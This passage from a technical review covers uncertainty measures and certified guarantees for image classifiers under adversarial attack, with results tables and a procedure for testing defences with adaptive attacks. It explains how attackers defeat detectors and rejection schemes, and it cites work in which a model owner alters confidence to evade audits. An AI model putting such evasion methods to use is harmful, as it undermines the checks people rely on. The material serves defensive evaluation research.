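The count ignores certified pictures, which the proxy can safely approve because no attack within r can change their labels. The method assumes that every uncertified picture is vulnerable, though some may not be. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, α′ is 2.7%, so the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified pictures out of 500 calibration pictures.

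On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of pictures and smoothing certified 70.1%. The proxy used one run of the network to decide whether to approve each picture, while smoothing used 1,950. Both methods need another 50 runs to choose the label. Calibrating the proxy on 500 pictures takes about a million runs, but it saves that many compared with smoothing after roughly 500 new pictures. If a user runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a picture, the system approves 72.4% of pictures and needs 829 runs on average.

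The proxy loses ground at larger radii. The table gives results for the same network, with α = 5%.

| Radius | Smoothing: certified | Smoothing: wrong labels among these | Proxy: approved | Proxy: wrong labels among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 20% | 56.1% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17% | 46.3% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 13% | 29.0% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 10% | none | – |

Approving an unchanged label counts as a success under the guarantee even if the label is wrong, so the wrong labels in this table aren't false approvals. At r = 0.14, about one approved label in seven was wrong. The proxy has a lower error rate than smoothing because it approves fewer pictures, mainly those with high confidence, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

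With labelled calibration pictures, the same mathematics could limit the share of inputs for which the system approves a wrong label, whatever caused the mistake. The system would have to reject more pictures, because it would also have to avoid the network's ordinary errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues control only changed labels, so they can calibrate with unlabelled pictures.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with a version of PGD designed to defeat smoothing. With r = 0.12, false approvals were 0.7% of all inputs, below the 5% limit. The same approach works for text. When an attacker could insert one token into a news article, the proxy approved 71% of topic labels, compared with 89% for the full certificate. With five inserted tokens, the proxy approved 4.5% and the full certificate 14.6%.

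### Individual inputs and groups

Apart from the full smoothing certificate, all these guarantees are averages over inputs. Coverage of 90% can mean 100% on an easy four fifths of the inputs and 50% on the rest. A user who sees one prediction set can't tell which group the input belongs to.

The coverage guarantee applies to all sets together, so the error rate can be higher among sets that contain a single label. This matters most if a system acts only on those sets. Suppose it processes 1,000 inputs with a coverage of 90%, so that 100 sets miss the correct label. If 400 of the sets contain one label, all 100 misses could be among them, and a quarter of the labels it acts on would be wrong.

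The limit on false approvals has the same weakness, because it caps them at 5% of all inputs rather than 5% of approved ones. An attack could have changed up to 9% of the approved labels when the proxy approves 56% of inputs, and up to 17% when it approves 29%.

Using CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how unevenly the risk is distributed. They counted the clean images that the proxy approved even though the certificate had failed. Calibration controls this quantity, and the target was 2.97% at r = 0.12.

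| Class | Approved by the proxy | Approved without a certificate, share of all pictures | Share of approved pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The average met the target, but four of the ten classes exceeded it. The smoothing bound allows an attack to raise the figure for trucks from 3.5% to as much as 5.7%, above the promised 5%. For cats and deer, about one approval in eight had no certificate. The risk was also concentrated just above the threshold. It was 10–11% for pictures with a proxy score between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth.

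A separate threshold for each class would correct some of this imbalance, but each threshold needs its own calibration examples. At 99 examples per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 99,000. Separate thresholds still wouldn't protect smaller groups within a class, such as cats photographed at night, unless someone identified those groups in advance.

### Attackers outside the assumptions

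The robust guarantees allow for an attacker who alters every input, but they assume that the clean originals are drawn the same way as during calibration. An attacker who can choose the originals can find and repeatedly submit a picture from a weak class, or one whose altered version gets a wrong label and often passes the test. The guarantees are averages over ordinary pictures, so they don't cover this attack. Adding fresh noise on each attempt makes the proxy's decision vary but doesn't restore the guarantee.

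The guarantee also assumes that the attack stays within the chosen radius. In the first example, the threshold of 0.95 allowed for an increase of 0.15 in the correct label's score. If an attacker changes the picture more than expected and raises that score by 0.20, a correct label with a clean score of 0.78 moves to 0.98 and drops out of the set. The same can happen if the attacker rotates the picture or covers part of it, since even a small rotation can be very large in ℓ2 distance. The system does not flag inputs that lie outside the assumed ball, and the set it returns may contain only one label, which is wrong.

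## What would a satisfactory uncertainty measure have to do?

A satisfactory measure has to meet nine requirements at once, because a measure can pass one test perfectly and still be useless. For example, a score that never changes is completely stable, and a system that rejects every input never accepts a wrong label. Each requirement also needs a test that a poor measure would fail.

### What the score should mean

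Anyone proposing an uncertainty measure should state which label counts as correct, whether that is the inherited label, the label people would give the altered picture, or the Bayes-optimal label. The measure should then be tested against that label on inputs where the three differ, such as the 727 altered pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' study that no longer fitted their labels. A score meant to predict human judgement fails if it gives low uncertainty to pictures where most people disagree with the classifier.

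Under attack, wrong labels should get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. A tester can check this by computing the AUROC of the scores for separating wrong labels from right ones, using attacked inputs alone. The measure fails if the AUROC is 0.5 or less.

The measure should also work when nobody knows what share of inputs an attacker has altered. An evaluator can test this by keeping the threshold fixed, varying that share from 0% to 100%, and recording the error rate among accepted labels. The measure fails if this rate exceeds the user's limit at any share.

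Finally, the score should be informative about the individual input. Nobody can check a probability against one outcome, so the nearest test uses small groups, such as each class or each narrow range of scores. If a system has a stated error rate of 5% and accepts 100 pictures of cats, it should make about 5 errors, give or take 2. Twelve errors would be strong evidence that the stated rate doesn't hold for cats.

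### What the score should withstand

The score has to hold up against an attacker who knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner tested a network with an extra class for adversarial examples, which caught 98.5% of them on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that there is no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. It says that Carlini and Wagner included such attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and that they regret not making this clear.

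The uncertainty score should resist both attacks that lower it for wrong labels and attacks that raise it for right labels. A test of the score needs to include both kinds of attack on every input.

A model's owner can also inflate its uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that an owner can always find weights that change the model's confidence in a chosen region of inputs, and demonstrates a practical way to do this that is meant to evade audits of accuracy. Comparing confidence with accuracy in each group of inputs could expose the change if the auditor examines the right group.

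If an attack exceeds the assumed threat model, the measure should produce more rejections, not more accepted errors. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested this on MNIST with an adversarially trained classifier that rejected low-confidence digits. The attack defeated it on 8.4% of digits with changes up to 0.3, the limit used in training, and on every digit at 0.4. Changes that large can alter what people see, but a system that fails this abruptly gives its user no warning.

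### What the score should cost

A measure should stay informative, with small prediction sets and few abstentions. Tests of this have to include slightly altered inputs as well as clean ones. Chen and colleagues examined the method of Stutz, Hein and Schiele, which trains confidence to fall towards the edge of the perturbation ball. On MNIST, it rejected 1.82% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of digits, some change of at most 0.02 (about 5 brightness levels) caused a rejection. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign and needs a person to take over.

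The measure should also require little enough computation to run at the scale of its intended use, which one can test by counting how many times the network must run per input. The evidence for slow methods is also weaker, because researchers test them on fewer inputs. If a method has no failures on 500 inputs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence).

### Stability against flagging

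The requirement to flag wrong labels conflicts with the requirement to resist inflation. Suppose that uncertainty scores run from 0 to 1. A clean input x with a correct label should score at most 0.1, and an input x′ within ε of it with a wrong label should score at least 0.9. The score u must then change at an average rate of at least

|u(x′) − u(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ 0.8/ε

For ε = 8/255, the score has to rise by about 25 per unit, where one unit is the full range from black to white. That is 0.1 per brightness level. If the nearest wrong label is only two levels away, the score has to rise by 0.4 per level.

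A score this steep helps an attacker who wants correct labels rejected. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 per level, the system rejects scores above 0.5, and the label stays correct for changes of up to seven levels. A change of five levels then gets a correct label rejected. To prevent this, the score would have to stay low until the label changes and then jump. With two classes, such a score would let anyone correct every wrong label by switching each flagged label to the other class.

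A stable score can stay too low to flag an adversarial example. If the score can't change by more than 0.15 within the ball, an adversarial example made from a clean input with a score of 0.1 scores at most 0.25, and the system accepts it. For a score averaged over normal noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothing bound shows that the input must move at least 2.56σ for the score to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With σ = 0.5, that distance is 1.28. Within the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a score that starts at 0.1 can't rise above 0.39.

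The two requirements conflict only when the label changes inside the ball. If the label is right throughout the ball, a low score everywhere is both stable and correct. The same is true of a high score everywhere if the label is wrong throughout.

Peng's model, one of the robust classifiers that Ledda and colleagues tested, labels about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and about 71% under attack, so an attack can change a correct label on roughly 22% of pictures. A system could give these pictures a high uncertainty score throughout the ball, including on the clean version. The score would be stable and would flag the attacks, but the system would reject almost a quarter of the clean pictures that it labels correctly. Making the classifier more robust reduces the number of pictures whose correct labels an attack can change.

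### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system tolerates small changes and may reject larger ones. They start with an ordinary classifier and reject every input within a distance δε of its decision boundary, where the label changes. Let m be the distance from a correctly labeled clean input to the boundary. Two conditions matter:

- If m > (α + δ)ε, no change up to αε causes a rejection.
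- If m ≥ (1 − δ)ε, no change up to ε produces an accepted wrong label.

If ε is 8 brightness levels and δ is 1/4, the system rejects inputs within 2 levels of the boundary. A picture 6 levels from the boundary keeps its label for any change of less than 4 levels. Larger changes may cause a rejection, but the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted, because that would take a change of more than 8 levels. Without the option to reject, a change of just over 6 levels could produce a wrong label.

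A larger δ catches more wrong labels but makes correct ones easier to reject. The best balance is δ = (1 − α)/2, which requires a distance to the boundary of about (1 + α)ε/2. If the system may reject any altered input (α = 0), this distance is ε/2, which agrees with the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. If it must tolerate changes up to ε/2, the distance is 3ε/4, as in the example. If it must tolerate every change up to ε, rejection doesn't help. Chen and colleagues prove that their general bound can't be improved for all data.

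Their practical version runs PGD on each received picture and rejects it if PGD finds a nearby picture that the classifier labels differently. On CIFAR-10, they chose a search radius of 1.4 brightness levels so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean pictures it labels correctly. A wider search would catch more attacks but also reject more clean pictures.

The table shows the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on which their attacks succeeded, meaning that the system accepted a wrong label or rejected an input it should tolerate. In the first column of results, the system has to tolerate only clean pictures. In the other two, it also has to tolerate changes up to a twentieth of ε, which is 0.4 or 0.8 brightness levels.

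| Method | ε = 8/255, clean pictures tolerated | ε = 8/255, tiny changes tolerated | ε = 16/255, tiny changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence trained to fall (Stutz and colleagues) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| TRADES, rejecting near the boundary | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

The boundary check reduced the attacker's success rate by about 7 percentage points at both limits, but the attacker still succeeded on 43% of pictures at the usual limit.

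Other requirements also conflict. Allowing for larger attacks makes prediction sets bigger. Reliable guarantees for small groups require more labeled examples from each group. A threshold strict enough for mostly attacked inputs makes the classifier abstain needlessly when there is no attack.

### How to test a measure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can bypass it. A test can therefore refute a claim of robustness but can't fully confirm it. The recommendations of Feng and colleagues, combined with the general guidance on adaptive attacks, lead to the following procedure:

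1. State the attacker's goal, limits and knowledge, which must include the uncertainty score. Choose the rejection threshold on clean data before the attack.
2. Keep dropout and other random parts switched on, but fix the normalization layers. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the separate losses.
3. Check that the code applies softmax only once. With ten classes, a second softmax can't give any class a probability above 0.23, so the loss never falls below 1.46, even on clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly with near certainty.
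4. Monitor the gradients during the attack. If many are exactly zero, rescale the logits or use an attack that needs no gradients.
5. Attack the label and the uncertainty score together.
6. Enlarge the perturbation limit until the attack succeeds.

PGD+, from Feng and colleagues, is one way to carry out step 5. It attacks the label first and then the uncertainty, and the second stage doesn't require the correct label. Feng and colleagues found it stronger than spending the same 80 steps on the label alone or on a weighted sum of both goals. A full test also needs the reverse attack, which raises the uncertainty of correct labels without changing them.

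A weighted sum can steer the search away from successful attacks. Suppose an attack maximizes −ln p_y − 10u, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and the system accepts inputs with u up to 0.3. One altered picture still has the correct label, with p_y = 0.9 and u = 0.1, and scores −0.89. Another has a wrong label, with p_y = 0.3 and u = 0.25, and scores −1.30. The search ranks the first picture higher, although only the second is a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, since a higher value doesn't always mean a stronger attack. This may be why Kalita and Singh's attack changed so few labels when it gave a high weight to stability.

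Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout uncertainty failed because the uncertainty was computed from probabilities instead of logits, and no single weight balanced it against the size of the change to the input. Their second attack used a different loss and succeeded, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

Tramèr and colleagues also recommend an attack that needs no uncertainty term. The attacker picks a clean picture from another class and alters the input until its features inside the network match the picture's. If the uncertainty score depends only on those features, the altered input gets nearly the same low score as the clean picture.

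Enlarging the limit in step 6 helps show whether the attack works. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. A system that gives a fixed answer to each input can then label at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set correctly, so a higher measured accuracy means the attack is failing. If a Bayesian network still seems robust at large limits, Feng and colleagues advise attacking a few fixed networks drawn from it.

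*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists further checks on the attack. Many small steps should work better than one large step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat thousands of random changes. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't improve the result. According to the paper, useless defences may still pass every check. It also recommends publishing code and trained models, and mentions a team that spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them.

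Several attacks together can be much stronger than the best single one. Suppose one attack fools the system on the first two of four inputs, and another fools it only on the third. Accuracy is 50% under the first attack and 75% under the second, but an attacker who can choose the better attack for each input lowers it to 25%. When testing how well a measure ranks labels by uncertainty, the tester should likewise keep the lowest uncertainty found for each wrong label and the highest found for each right one.

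As a final plausibility check, a tester can use Tramèr's theorem to compare the robustness claimed for a rejecting classifier at ε with the best robustness known for an ordinary classifier at ε/2.

### What to report

Results for clean and attacked inputs should be reported separately, because combining them can hide a failure. Suppose 100 clean inputs have correct labels and an uncertainty score of 0.1. Another 100 inputs are under attack. Fifty of these have wrong labels and a score of 0.5, and the other 50 have correct labels and a score of 0.6. The AUROC for all 200 inputs is 0.67, which makes the score look useful. The AUROC for the attacked inputs alone is 0, because every wrong label has a lower uncertainty score than every correct one.

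At the fixed threshold, a report should give the share of inputs answered and the error rate among those answers. Call these a and e for clean inputs and a′ and e′ for attacked ones. If a share r of the inputs is under attack, the error rate among all answers is

[(1 − r)ae + ra′e′] / [(1 − r)a + ra′]

For example, a system might answer 90% of clean inputs with 2% errors, and 30% of attacked inputs with 40% errors:

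| Attacked share of inputs | Inputs answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 89% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 84% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 40.0% |

The result always lies between e and e′, so the larger of the two is the worst case for any share. Readers can use the four separate figures to calculate the result for the share they expect, as long as the attack stays the same, but they can't do this from a single average. Sournac and colleagues summarize their benchmark by weighting clean and attacked results equally, but they also report the two separately.

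Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks that a tampering detector catches when it falsely flags 1% of clean inputs. The detector with the extra class had to flag 40% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures to catch 70% of attacks. If 1% of inputs were attacks, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine, compared with about 41% if it caught the same share of attacks while flagging only 1% of clean inputs.

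The AUROC and AUGRC measure how well a score ranks errors. Methods that output probabilities also need a Brier score against the stated target, and prediction sets need both their coverage and their average size. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy against the size of the changes that the system must tolerate, so that users can choose a point based on how bad a rejection is for them. A second curve should show accepted errors and rejections as the attack grows beyond the assumed limit. Sournac and colleagues test attack sizes only up to 8/255, the limit of their threat model.
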